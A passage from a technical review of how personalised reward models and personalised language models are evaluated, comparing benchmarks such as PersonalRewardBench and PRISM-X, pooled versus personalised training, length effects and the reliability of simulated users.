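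More choices per user should help a personalised model, but they can help a pooled model more if it had too little data. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the TL;DR summaries with 20 seen and 20 unseen workers. When each seen worker supplied 100 training pairs, LoRe led the pooled model by 5.0 points for seen workers and 6.2 for unseen workers. With 150 pairs each, the leads fell to 3.0 and 2.4 points.

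**How strong the pooled model is.** *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on TL;DR with a newer general-purpose reward model. Without any training on the summaries, this model scored 64.5% for seen workers. A pooled model trained on its features, with 100 examples per worker, scored 63.2%, presumably because it overfitted. A personalised model should therefore have to beat both the untrained reward model and a pooled model with enough data to train properly.

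As a further control, the developer can repeat the test after replacing each user's embedding or weights with another user's, which takes little extra work. If accuracy hardly falls, the gain over the pooled model didn't come from modelling each user's tastes.

### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and ChatbotArena. For PRISM, they paired all the responses within each turn and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 points. They then applied three filters to both datasets:

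1. **Users:** they kept people with at least five pairs, which removed more than 10,000 of ChatbotArena's 13,383 users.
2. **Prompts:** GPT-4o-mini removed prompts on which reasonable users would be unlikely to disagree about the answer. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
3. **Pairs:** five language models judged each pair, with the responses in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which all five agreed.

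This left 723 PRISM participants with 16,705 pairs, a median of 22 each, and 131 ChatbotArena users with 1,338 pairs, a median of 7 each. Half of the users were test users. The methods could learn from the first half of each test user's conversations and tune on the next 20%. The final 30% was held out.

The last filter keeps pairs on which language models disagree, which may not be the pairs on which people disagree. Some pairs probably passed because the two responses were about equally good, and users may have chosen between those almost at random. The filter also removes the pairs that are easiest for a prompted language model. One of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, was later tested as a judge, so low scores for prompted judges are partly a result of the filtering.

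The table shows accuracy on PRISM for Llama models of three sizes. The 95% margins are about 1.2 points for the prompted judges and GPO (group preference optimisation), and 1.7 for the other methods.

| Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judge, no user information | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Prompted judge with demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Prompted judge with notes on past conversations | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
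| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe (best version) | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| GPO | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | not run |
| PAL | 56.8% | 54.2% | not run |
| **Pooled reward model, fine-tuned** | **61.7%** | **64.3%** | **63.5%** |
| Same, with SynthesizeMe personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Same, with personas and examples | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

No personalised method beat the pooled reward model by more than the margin of error. VPL, the best of the three existing personalised reward models, scored 3.4 points below it at the smallest size and 6.1 points below at the middle size. Adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model improved its score in only one of six combinations, the 70B model with personas, by 0.5 points. The other five scored between 0.1 and 1.6 points lower than the pooled model alone. Results were similar on ChatbotArena, where the pooled model scored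 68–71% and adding SynthesizeMe gained at most 1.4 points, with margins of error of about 5 points.

The comparison with GPO, VPL and PAL favours the pooled model, which trained on all the unfiltered data. For PRISM, this was 43,532 pairs, including some from the test users' earlier conversations. The personalised methods needed users with enough history, so they trained on far fewer pairs, perhaps 6,500 if the 280 training users supplied their share. The versions with personas are a fairer comparison because they trained on the same pairs as the pooled model, although only 59% of those pairs had a persona.

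SynthesizeMe improved prompted judges, by 3.4 points at the largest model size. It also helped all seven other judges tested on PRISM, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 56.5% to 57.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might infer more from the same history. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past choices are more useful than demographics. That holds for the two larger Llama models, but with the smallest, demographics did better than any SynthesizeMe prompt.

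### LoRe on PRISM

Bose and colleagues got very different results from the same dataset. They kept the 1,286 PRISM participants with at least six conversations and divided them at random into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They used half of each seen user's conversations for training and half of each unseen user's to fit that user's weights, then tested on the rest. This left fewer than four training pairs per person. The table shows average accuracy over 20 random splits, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

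| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reward model, no further training | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe beat the pooled model by 7 points for users seen in training and by 10 for unseen users. PAL matched LoRe on seen users but did worse than the pooled model on unseen ones.

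A 10-point gain from about four choices per person is surprisingly large, since four choices are too few to determine ten weights. LoRe's shared functions may have learned more than the pooled model about what everyone likes. Giving each user someone else's weights would test this.

### Why 55% and 71% don't conflict

The scores near 55% and those near 71% mostly come from different methods or different kinds of user. All of Ryan and colleagues' test users were new to VPL and PAL, so their results should be compared with those for Bose and colleagues' unseen users. VPL scored 58% in both studies, while PAL scored 54–57% in one and 59% in the other. The scores of about 71% come from PAL on seen users and from LoRe, which Ryan and colleagues didn't test.

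The held-out pairs also differed. PersonalRewardBench includes the closely matched pairs from later turns and excludes pairs on which language models agree. Bose and colleagues didn't filter for disagreement and, judging by their numbers, used roughly one pair per conversation.

The real disagreement is about whether personalised models beat pooled ones, and the strength of the pooled baseline matters most to that comparison. Bose and colleagues' pooled model was a single layer on top of a frozen reward model, trained on about 2,500 pairs. Ryan and colleagues adapted the language model itself, on about 17 times as many pairs. The two pooled models scored about the same, although Ryan and colleagues' test pairs were probably harder. A pooled model trained the way Ryan and colleagues trained theirs would presumably score higher on Bose and colleagues' pairs and reduce LoRe's lead, though it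 is unclear by how much.

### Newer comparisons on real choices

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on PRISM and TL;DR. Its method also uses weighted sums of shared functions, but it estimates the uncertainty about each user and gives uncertain estimates less influence in training. It predicted choices better than a pooled model, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF, for both seen and unseen users. The main comparison used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of Ryan and colleagues' middle model.

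Xu and colleagues tested their own method, PerSPL, on ChatbotArena in October 2026, with 25 labelled pairs per seen user and 12 per unseen user. They compared it with other methods, including MRM, which learns a starting point that a few training steps can adapt to each person.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reward model, no further training | 80.3% | 76.9% |
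| Pooled reward model | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 83.0% | 81.0% |

LoRe beats the pooled model by only 1.0 point for seen users and 0.3 for unseen users, even though each person supplied several times as many pairs as in the PRISM test. Neither lead is convincing, because the standard deviations across five runs range from 1.4 to 3.0 points.

PerSPL leads by nearly 3 points, but it trains on extra data. It takes a large set of responses that nobody has judged, predicts which ones each user would like, and trains on the high-confidence predictions. A pooled model could also be trained this way. Xu and colleagues left out such methods because they can't represent differences between users, but including one would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra responses alone.

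The pooled model's 80% accuracy here is about ten points above the 68–71% that Ryan and colleagues found on data from the same website. Their filtering and the newer reward model that Xu and colleagues started from probably explain much of the difference. A personalised model's accuracy means little without the pooled model's score on the same pairs.

### PReF and Personalized RewardBench

Some similar tests use simulated choices instead of real users' choices. Shenfeld and colleagues trained PReF on simulated choices for PRISM participants, then had a language model play the participants and compare PReF's responses with non-personalised ones. PReF's responses won 77% of comparisons after five answers from a new user and 80% after ten. When the model was instead prompted with participants' own written instructions for an AI system, its responses won 62%. PReF was about 10 points ahead of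 a pooled reward model.

The gains are large, but language models both made the training choices and judged the results. PReF could therefore do well by learning how a language model imagines PRISM participants, an advantage that the participants' own instructions don't provide.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. PReF learned from each person's first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised revision of it. They preferred the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. This doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation, because revisions chosen by a pooled reward model might also have beaten the default.

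*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works differently from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. It starts from 2,830 questions by different people, each with a list of what that person needed from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that met those needs and another that deliberately did not. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

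The best model tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72–76% without any information about the user and 98–99% when given the person's list of needs. The test's pairs therefore have clear right answers, unlike many of PRISM's, where inconsistent choices may limit accuracy to around 80%. However, human raters found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with about 4.9 for the preferred answers, so a model can do fairly well without information about the user.

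Ma and colleagues also trained pooled and personalised reward models on ChatbotArena data. They adapted the personalised methods to use a profile instead of past choices, because each person in the benchmark has only one question. With an eight-billion-parameter network, the pooled model averaged 59% over the three subject areas, while GPO reached 65% and VPL 67%. With a three-billion-parameter network, the pooled model scored 70% and beat every personalised model of either size, so testing only the larger network would have suggested that personalisation helps.

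### Accuracy on pairs and better responses

Even a real gain in accuracy may not lead to better responses, because predicting a choice between two given responses is easier than picking the best of many. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others, and suppose it ranks the other responses perfectly. Only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so the reward model is right on about 90% of pairs. But in best-of-16 sampling, the chance that at least one candidate has the flaw is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, and whenever that happens the user is shown a flawed response.

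Ma and colleagues checked how well accuracy predicts such results. They ranked six general reward models by accuracy, then used each for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning with a small language model. Another language model judged whether the answers met each person's needs. Accuracy on PersonalRewardBench's PRISM pairs hardly predicted the order of the results. The rank correlation was 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical orders.

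The paper presents its own benchmark as a much better predictor, but the benchmark's correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37. With six models, a random order would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark came second of the six in both uses. The reinforcement learning was also an unusually harsh test because it was run without a KL penalty. Two of the six trained models ended up worse than the untrained one.

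Another reason for the gap is that the responses in a test set may be very different from those a deployed system has to choose between. Many PRISM pairs compare a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, while a deployed system chooses among several fluent answers from a single model. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this kind of choice in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using nine datasets of tasks such as writing headlines and answering questions. They generated 64 candidates for each prompt and measured how closely each matched the wording of a reference text written by the user. On every dataset, the best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of the improvement available from always picking the closest match. On long answers to questions, it never did better than taking a single sample.

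The available improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because part of it depends on how overlapping wording is measured. Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared two such measures and found that both ranked the same candidate best only 12–37% of the time. Still, a ranking model with about three million parameters, trained on the language model's own candidates, beat the eight-billion-parameter general reward models on all nine datasets. One of those large models did better still after training on the same candidates. A developer who plans to use best-of-N should therefore collect at least some of the training and test pairs from the language model that will write the answers.

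## Testing personalised models with the people they were trained for

A more direct test is to let a personalised model write its own answers and ask the person whose feedback shaped it to judge them. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X, published in May 2026. In September 2025, about 22 months after giving their original feedback, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model with P-DPO and another with pooled DPO, both on the same PRISM data.

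The pooled DPO model makes this experiment more informative than the human tests of PReF and FSPO, which compared personalised answers only with unpersonalised ones.

### Four models and four topics

Every participant talked to all four models:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and only Meta's own general preference training.
- **Pooled DPO:** the base model after one pass of ordinary DPO over the PRISM preference pairs.
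- **P-DPO:** the base model after one pass of P-DPO, used with the participant's own embedding.
- **Prompting:** an untuned Llama model with information about the participant in its system prompt.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of prompting, which combined a model of either 8 or 70 billion parameters with one of two prompts. One prompt contained only demographic details, and the other added the participant's 2023 statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their survey answers and past choices. The researchers also instructed all the models to keep answers to around 50 words.

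Participants completed four rounds in random order, each on a different topic. Three used PRISM's conversation types: unguided, values and controversy. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was not in PRISM, so it tested whether the benefits of training carry over to a new topic.

Each round had three stages:

1. **First response.** The participant wrote one prompt and saw the four responses side by side. They picked the one they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised.
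2. **Parallel conversations.** They continued talking to all four models, in separate panels, for at least two minutes. They could choose which model to address first and how much to say to each.
3. **Judgements.** They ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to 10 dollars.

The models' positions on the screen were random, and their anonymous labels changed every round. The first choice is the cleanest comparison, because all four models had answered the same prompt. After that, the conversations diverged, and a participant's opinion of a model could depend on what they had asked it.

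The researchers collected the bids using a standard procedure from economics. They told participants that a computer would pick one of the models and compare the bid for it with a fixed cost price. A participant who had bid at least that price would get the subscription at the cost price. Participants could therefore miss a good deal by bidding too low or overpay by bidding too high. But the researchers never sold any subscriptions, as they explained afterwards, so nobody lost money by bidding carelessly.

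### Which models participants preferred

The base model received 22.0% of first choices. The table compares the other three models with it. The last column gives the p-value for the gap between P-DPO and pooled DPO, corrected for the number of comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Pooled DPO | P-DPO | Prompting | P-value, P-DPO against pooled DPO |
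| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of first choices | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% | .054 |
| Chance of ranking first, relative to base | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 | .31 |
| Rating, relative to base | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 | .035 |
| Weekly bid, relative to base | +33 cents | +43 cents | −22 cents | .052 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model on every measure, and prompting did worse than the base model. The difference between the two tuned models is much less certain. Only the rating gap is significant at the usual .05 threshold, although p-values of .035 and .054 are nearly the same strength of evidence. All four measures favour P-DPO, but they aren't independent evidence because the same people judged the same conversations.

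The size of the gap is more informative than its p-value. P-DPO led pooled DPO by 1.5 rating points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8, while ratings had a standard deviation of 22 points after adjusting for the model, the topic and how generously each participant rated overall. Pooled DPO achieved about three-quarters of P-DPO's improvement in ratings. Based on the rankings, P-DPO would beat the base model in 59% of comparisons, pooled DPO would beat it in 58%, and P-DPO would beat pooled DPO in 51%, with an interval from 49% to 53%. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a big average benefit from this version of P-DPO over pooled DPO.

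Participants also rated P-DPO slightly higher than pooled DPO for engagement (by 1.8 points) and personalisation (by 1.5). The personalisation ratings seem to reflect how much participants liked a response more than whether they could detect personalisation. In 79% of rounds, the first response that felt most personalised was also the one the participant liked most. Participants rated prompting 3.9 points less personalised than the base model, although the prompt included their details and the base model had no information about them.

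On emotional wellbeing, the topic absent from training, pooled DPO was rated 3.7 points higher than the base model and P-DPO 5.3 points higher. On the three original topics, the gains were 4.5 and 6.0 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the benefits of tuning carry over to new topics, since the differences between the new and original topics are well within what chance could produce. The data are also consistent with a benefit up to four points smaller on the new topic, so they are good evidence that some of the improvement carries over, but not that all of it does.

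The regression results put P-DPO's lead over pooled DPO at 2.7 points on controversial subjects, 1.8 on values, 1.6 on wellbeing and −0.3 when participants could talk about anything. Each lead has a margin of error of more than 2.5 points, and tests found no significant differences between topics, though the order is roughly what one would expect if personalisation helps most where people disagree.

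### What each comparison isolates

Comparing pooled DPO with the base model measures the whole effect of training on PRISM feedback when the model isn't told who gave it. That effect includes generally better answers, a more popular style, and any link the model learns between the kinds of question people ask and the kinds of answer they like.

The pooled DPO model was also trained on these participants' feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stranger would like it. A participant's own choices probably had little direct effect on the model, because one person supplied less than 0.1% of the data if all 1,396 people with conversations were included. But strangers may differ from PRISM participants in other ways, such as what they use a chatbot for.

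The comparison between P-DPO and pooled DPO comes closest to measuring the value of knowing the user, but the two models also differ in ways unrelated to individual taste. P-DPO's soft tokens and two-part loss may help by themselves, which would explain why its small gain on the TL;DR workers' real choices was as large for unseen workers as for seen ones.

As in tests on held-out choices, a better control would be the same P-DPO model with either the generic embedding or another participant's embedding. PRISM-X has no such control, but adding one would need no further training, only a fifth panel on the screen or a second session.

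*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models by merging them, includes a small comparison of this kind. One of its authors chose between image captions according to each of two descriptions, "Picture Book" and "Magazine Editor", and supplied about 100 usable choices for each. The same person then compared the two resulting models on new images. Which model they preferred depended on the description they were following, so each model had learned something specific to its own feedback. But one person playing two deliberately different roles is a far easier case than 530 people with their own mixed tastes.

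### Failed responses

About 6.7% of conversations in PRISM-X contained an error message in place of a response, mostly because no GPU was available. The pooled DPO model failed more often than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a model's rating by 56 points, so the results depend on how the analysis treats these failures.

Kirk and colleagues kept nearly all the data and adjusted for failures statistically. They also repeated the analysis in other ways and report that the main findings hold. The tuned models' advantage over the base model does hold, but P-DPO's lead over pooled DPO changes a good deal.

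| Treatment of failures | Pooled DPO, rating above base | P-DPO, rating above base | P-DPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 2.26 | 6.30 | 4.0 |
| Adjust for them (main analysis) | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.5 |
| Drop failed conversations | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.9 |
| Drop rounds with any failure | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.7 |
| Drop participants with any failure | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.4 |

Dropping every round with a failure seems safest. A model's rating also rose by 1.7 points when another model failed on its first turn, so the other conversations in those rounds are not quite comparable with the rest. Dropping these rounds keeps 88% of the ratings and reduces P-DPO's lead to 0.7 points, about one standard error. The one clearly significant difference in the earlier table may therefore be partly due to pooled DPO's hardware problems.

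The first-choice result is more stable. Participants chose P-DPO's response about 1.12 times as often as pooled DPO's, both in the main analysis and when rounds with failures are excluded. This is the better evidence that P-DPO had some real advantage, though the result was at most borderline significant.

### Response length

Tuning also made the answers longer. The first response averaged 306 characters for the base model, 355 for the two tuned models and 262 for prompting. PRISM participants tended to favour longer responses in 2023, and the tuned models learned to produce them despite the 50-word instruction.

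Each additional 100 characters in a response multiplied its chance of being a participant's first choice, relative to its rivals, by about 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters in pooled DPO's responses would multiply its chance by $1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$. Participants chose pooled DPO 1.31 times as often as the base model, so length could explain most of its advantage. Kirk and colleagues repeated the main analyses controlling for length. The table gives each effect relative to the base model, before and after this adjustment.

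| Measure | Pooled DPO | P-DPO | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Ranking first | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating | +4.3 → +2.5 | +5.8 → +3.3 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

Pooled DPO loses its advantage in first choices, and both tuned models lose about 40% of their advantage in ratings. P-DPO keeps a significant advantage on all three measures, though only narrowly in first choices. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual personalisation does more than lengthen the text.

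The comparison with the base model can't establish that, because P-DPO also learned everything that pooled training teaches. The relevant comparison is with pooled DPO, where the results are mixed. After the adjustment, the ratio between the two in first choices stays at 1.12, but P-DPO's lead in rankings disappears. Its lead in ratings falls from 1.5 points to 0.7, which is too small to distinguish from chance unless the adjustment made the estimate much more precise.

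Adjusting for length can also remove part of the benefit when someone prefers an answer because it covers more. In a full conversation, preference can also affect length, since people talk longer to a model they like and so get more text from it. This doesn't affect first choices, because the responses were complete before anyone expressed an opinion. To find out what personalisation adds beyond length, a developer could train both models with a penalty on longer answers instead of adjusting for length statistically afterwards.

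### Why knowing the user added so little

Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training a model on people with conflicting wishes makes it worse for each of them. They suggest that most users share enough preferences to benefit from one another's feedback, so pooled training captures most of the possible improvement.

They also suggest that the pooled model may already personalise a little by guessing people's tastes from their prompts, especially if participants returned to the subjects and style they had used in 2023. The wellbeing topic is a rough test of this. The pooled model had no training conversations on wellbeing, so if it relied on subjects to guess tastes, P-DPO's lead should have been larger there. The lead was 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 on the three original topics. This counts slightly against the idea that subjects reveal users' tastes, but a person's writing style could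 still reveal them on any topic.

Another possible reason is that P-DPO learned little about each person. With 16 to 30 preference pairs from a typical participant and one pass over the data, the ten weights that distinguish one participant from another may have stayed close to their starting values. Kirk and colleagues call for tests with larger and denser feedback. A developer could also check this directly by measuring how much the model's answers to a fixed prompt change when one user's embedding is swapped for another's.

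Participants' preferences might also have changed in the two years between training and testing, as they gained experience with AI. The share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Yet when the researchers showed participants their 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. When given the chance to edit the text, 47% did, changing an average of 121 characters. The researchers also sorted the wishes in the statements into 20 groups. Only the desire for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

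These figures probably overstate stability. Participants saw their old answer before saying whether they still agreed with it, and leaving it unchanged took no effort. Asking them to write a new statement would have been a harder test. PRISM had shown that people's stated preferences only weakly match what influences their choices, and P-DPO was trained on the choices. To find out whether participants' choices had changed, the researchers would have had to show them some of the same responses again.

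A pooled model may also have suited the people who returned better than those who didn't. About 38% of the people who took part in the original conversations came back. They were similar to the full sample in gender, education and religion, but somewhat older, with 26% aged 55 or over compared with 20%. Only 14 of the 60 participants from Asia returned. Kirk and colleagues compare the two groups' demographics but not their preferences, which could be compared using the original ratings. If a pooled reward model predicted the 2023 choices of returning participants better than the choices of those who didn't return, the experiment would have underestimated the value of personalisation.

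Finally, a small average gain can come from large benefits to a few people. A lead of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gained 1.5, or that one participant in ten gained 15 and the rest gained nothing. Four rounds per person are too few to tell which, because the difference between a participant's ratings of two models varies by about 31 points from round to round, giving a four-round average a standard error of about 15. Grouping participants by how unusual their 2023 choices were would be more informative than looking at them individually, because averaging over a large group would remove much of this noise.

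### Tuning against prompting

Prompting the model with information about the user lost to the base model on every main measure in PRISM-X, and P-DPO would beat it in 65% of comparisons. Kirk and colleagues write that adding this information "actively hurt" in their experiment. The result is surprising because most deployed assistants personalise this way.

The results for the four versions of prompting suggest a different explanation. After allowing for failures, prompting averaged about 58 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, almost the same as the 59 or so for that model without a profile. Prompting averaged about 52 with the 70-billion-parameter model, so most of the penalty came from the versions that used the larger model. Participants never saw the larger model without a profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the model. The larger model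 may have followed the 50-word instruction more closely. This would fit with the fact that prompting's disadvantage in first choices and rankings disappears after the adjustment for length.

The kind of profile made little difference to ratings. In the regression, the demographic prompt rated only 0.9 points below the prompt with a written summary, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. A footnote gives a much larger gap, with average ratings of 52 and 59. Those numbers closely match the averages for the two model sizes, so the footnote may have the wrong labels.

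Kirk and colleagues caution that they tested only small open models and didn't optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Their experiment also compares an untuned model given a profile with a tuned model given none. A developer could do both, so it would be more useful to know whether a profile improves a model that has already had pooled DPO, but PRISM-X doesn't establish this.

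There is some evidence that stronger models make better use of a user's profile. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests to a Chinese AI assistant, each with a user profile that includes details such as age, education and how often the user likes or dislikes answers. Whether adding the profile to the prompt helped depended on the model and the user. Only GPT-5.5 improved for all five user groups, which the benchmark defines by feedback habits. However, the judges were models trained to predict or imitate users, and a judge that also reads the profile may reward an answer for visibly using it, even if the user would not care.

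Tests with people suggest that how feedback is turned into text matters too. In *PREFINE* (2025), a model writes a story, criticises it as a simulated version of the user, and revises it. Actual users rated these stories above those from two simpler methods, although the system was not tuned for each user. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compares personas learned from feedback with ordinary persona prompting. Three volunteers compared 96 single answers and 100 tutoring conversations, and the learned personas won 56% of the time in both, counting ties as half. The two tests together gave 90 wins and 66 losses, a lead of 24, which is just inside the 95% margin of error of $1.96 \times \sqrt{90+66} \approx 24.5$. The volunteers judged how well each answer fitted a preference shown on the screen, so the test shows that the method can follow a known preference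 but doesn't measure whether it makes its own users happier.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalised prompting improves people's experience over several days. It randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots for daily conversations about relationships. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and the third had no personal information. Over five days, how useful and competent people found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Because each person used only one version, this design is less sensitive to small differences than PRISM-X, where participants saw all four models side by side. But it is closer to ordinary use, in which people rarely compare two assistants directly.

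## Testing with simulated users

Experiments like PRISM-X are rare, and most papers on personalisation use simulated users instead. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the cost of collecting feedback and the shortage of large datasets that cover general topics and record who made each choice.

Participants' pay is only part of that cost. At £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, the 530 people in PRISM-X earned about £5,500 between them. Getting the original participants back was harder, and most didn't return. Testing a new method on the same 530 people would mean recruiting them a third time. Simulated users are always available, so two research groups can test different methods on the same simulated users years apart.

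### Building a simulated user from a profile

Researchers usually simulate a user by giving a language model a description of a person and telling it to judge responses as that person would. For PRISM-X's simulation, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, self-described values and 2023 statement of how an AI should behave. They told GPT-4o to write casually, in no more than 50 words, and never to reveal that it was an AI. When ranking models, it had to consider only the participant's preferences.

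This profile came from the survey, which is a poor guide to participants' choices, and contained none of the choices themselves.

For *PERSONA*, a public testbed, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) invented both the users and their preferences. They took facts such as age and income from individual US census records, then added personality traits, values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and helped remove inconsistent profiles. This gave 1,586 personas, which they matched with randomly chosen PRISM prompts. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The testbed treats the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. It contains 317,200 of these pairs of answers, 200 per persona.

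Matching prompts to personas at random is useful because it stops a pooled model from guessing a user's taste from the subject of the prompt. But the rewritten answer is always the preferred one, so a pooled reward model could score well just by learning to recognise rewritten answers.

As a check, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas. Their choices mostly agreed with GPT-4's, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that people and GPT-4 interpret a persona's description similarly. It doesn't show that either can predict what a real person who fits the description would choose.

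### PRISM-X with simulated participants

PRISM-X allows a better check, because each simulated user has a real counterpart who judged the same four models. Kirk and colleagues ran the simulation in two main ways:

- **Judging transcripts:** GPT-4o read the participant's own conversations with the four models and ranked the models.
- **Holding new conversations:** GPT-4o received the topic, talked to all four models for as many turns as the participant had, and then ranked them.

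Judging transcripts is easier for GPT-4o, because they include what the participant asked. Holding new conversations is closer to normal practice, since developers who use simulated users usually have no human transcripts to give them. The researchers dropped rounds in which any model had failed, which left 1,855 rounds from 497 participants to compare.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Four models make six pairs, so

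$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. Suppose a participant ranks four systems, from best to worst, as P-DPO, pooled DPO, base, prompting, and the simulator ranks them as pooled DPO, base, P-DPO, prompting. They disagree about whether P-DPO beats pooled DPO and the base model, but agree on the other four pairs, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$.

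The table also gives the share of pairs in the same order, $(1+\tau)/2$, for each average τ. The overall correlation compares the strengths of the four models, which are estimated from everyone's rankings with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Overall correlation with people | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging transcripts | 0.99 | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
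| Holding new conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| People's consistency with themselves | – | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| Random ranking | – | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Simulated users reproduced the human ranking of all four models when they held new conversations. When they judged transcripts, they swapped only the top two, P-DPO and pooled DPO.

The simulated users did much worse at predicting individuals. Judging from how often each model came first in the human rankings, always naming P-DPO as the favourite would have been right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that after reading a profile and holding four conversations.

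A simulator can get the averages right without knowing anything about individuals. Imagine one that ignores the profile and picks a favourite at random, with the same probabilities as participants' first choices. Over many rounds it would reproduce those choices' overall shares, but it would match a given participant only

$$0.318^2 + 0.285^2 + 0.220^2 + 0.177^2 \approx 26\%$$

of the time. GPT-4o also favoured longer and more specific answers about as strongly as the participants did, which probably explains much of the overall match.

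The human figure of 0.57 is a demanding standard. Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same round. Participants gave both within minutes, about the same conversations, and would presumably be less consistent after new conversations on another day. Even a perfect copy of a participant would therefore probably score below 0.57 when holding new conversations. In a further version, GPT-4o started from the participant's actual opening message, but τ stayed at about 0.1.

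### Position, topics and style

Part of the problem was that GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. After new conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best in 45% of rounds and the last-listed model best in 7%. When it judged transcripts, the figures were 34% and 15%. Participants chose the model in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had randomised the order, so the bias didn't favour any one model on average, but it made individual rankings much noisier. If the order had been fixed, the bias could easily have decided the result.

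The simulated users also chose different topics from the human participants, often general policy debates such as universal basic income or remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration, and GPT-4o couldn't raise events from after its training. Conversations varied much less between simulated users than between people. The gap was widest on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

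Simulated users also wrote differently from people. A language model scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. People averaged 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users 2.3, because people wrote in fragments and made mistakes, while GPT-4o wrote polished prose even though it was told to be casual. Simulated users scored 3.4 for flattery and excessive agreement, compared with 1.2 for people, and often repeated phrases from their profiles.

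This changed the answers being tested, because the four models gave more specific and opinionated replies to simulated users than to people. It also changed how conversations developed: the model's next reply tended to become more agreeable after a person became more agreeable, but less agreeable after a simulated user did. A simulated test could therefore miss a model that increasingly flatters people as a conversation goes on.

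### How small a difference a simulator can detect

The human win rates imply strengths of about 0.31 for P-DPO, 0.30 for pooled DPO, 0.22 for the base model and 0.17 for prompting, assuming the strengths add up to 1, as is usual. The typical error in the simulated strengths was 0.010 to 0.012. The gap between P-DPO and prompting is more than ten times that error, so the simulation could detect it easily. But the gap between P-DPO and pooled DPO is only about as large as the error, so their order in the ranking is less certain.

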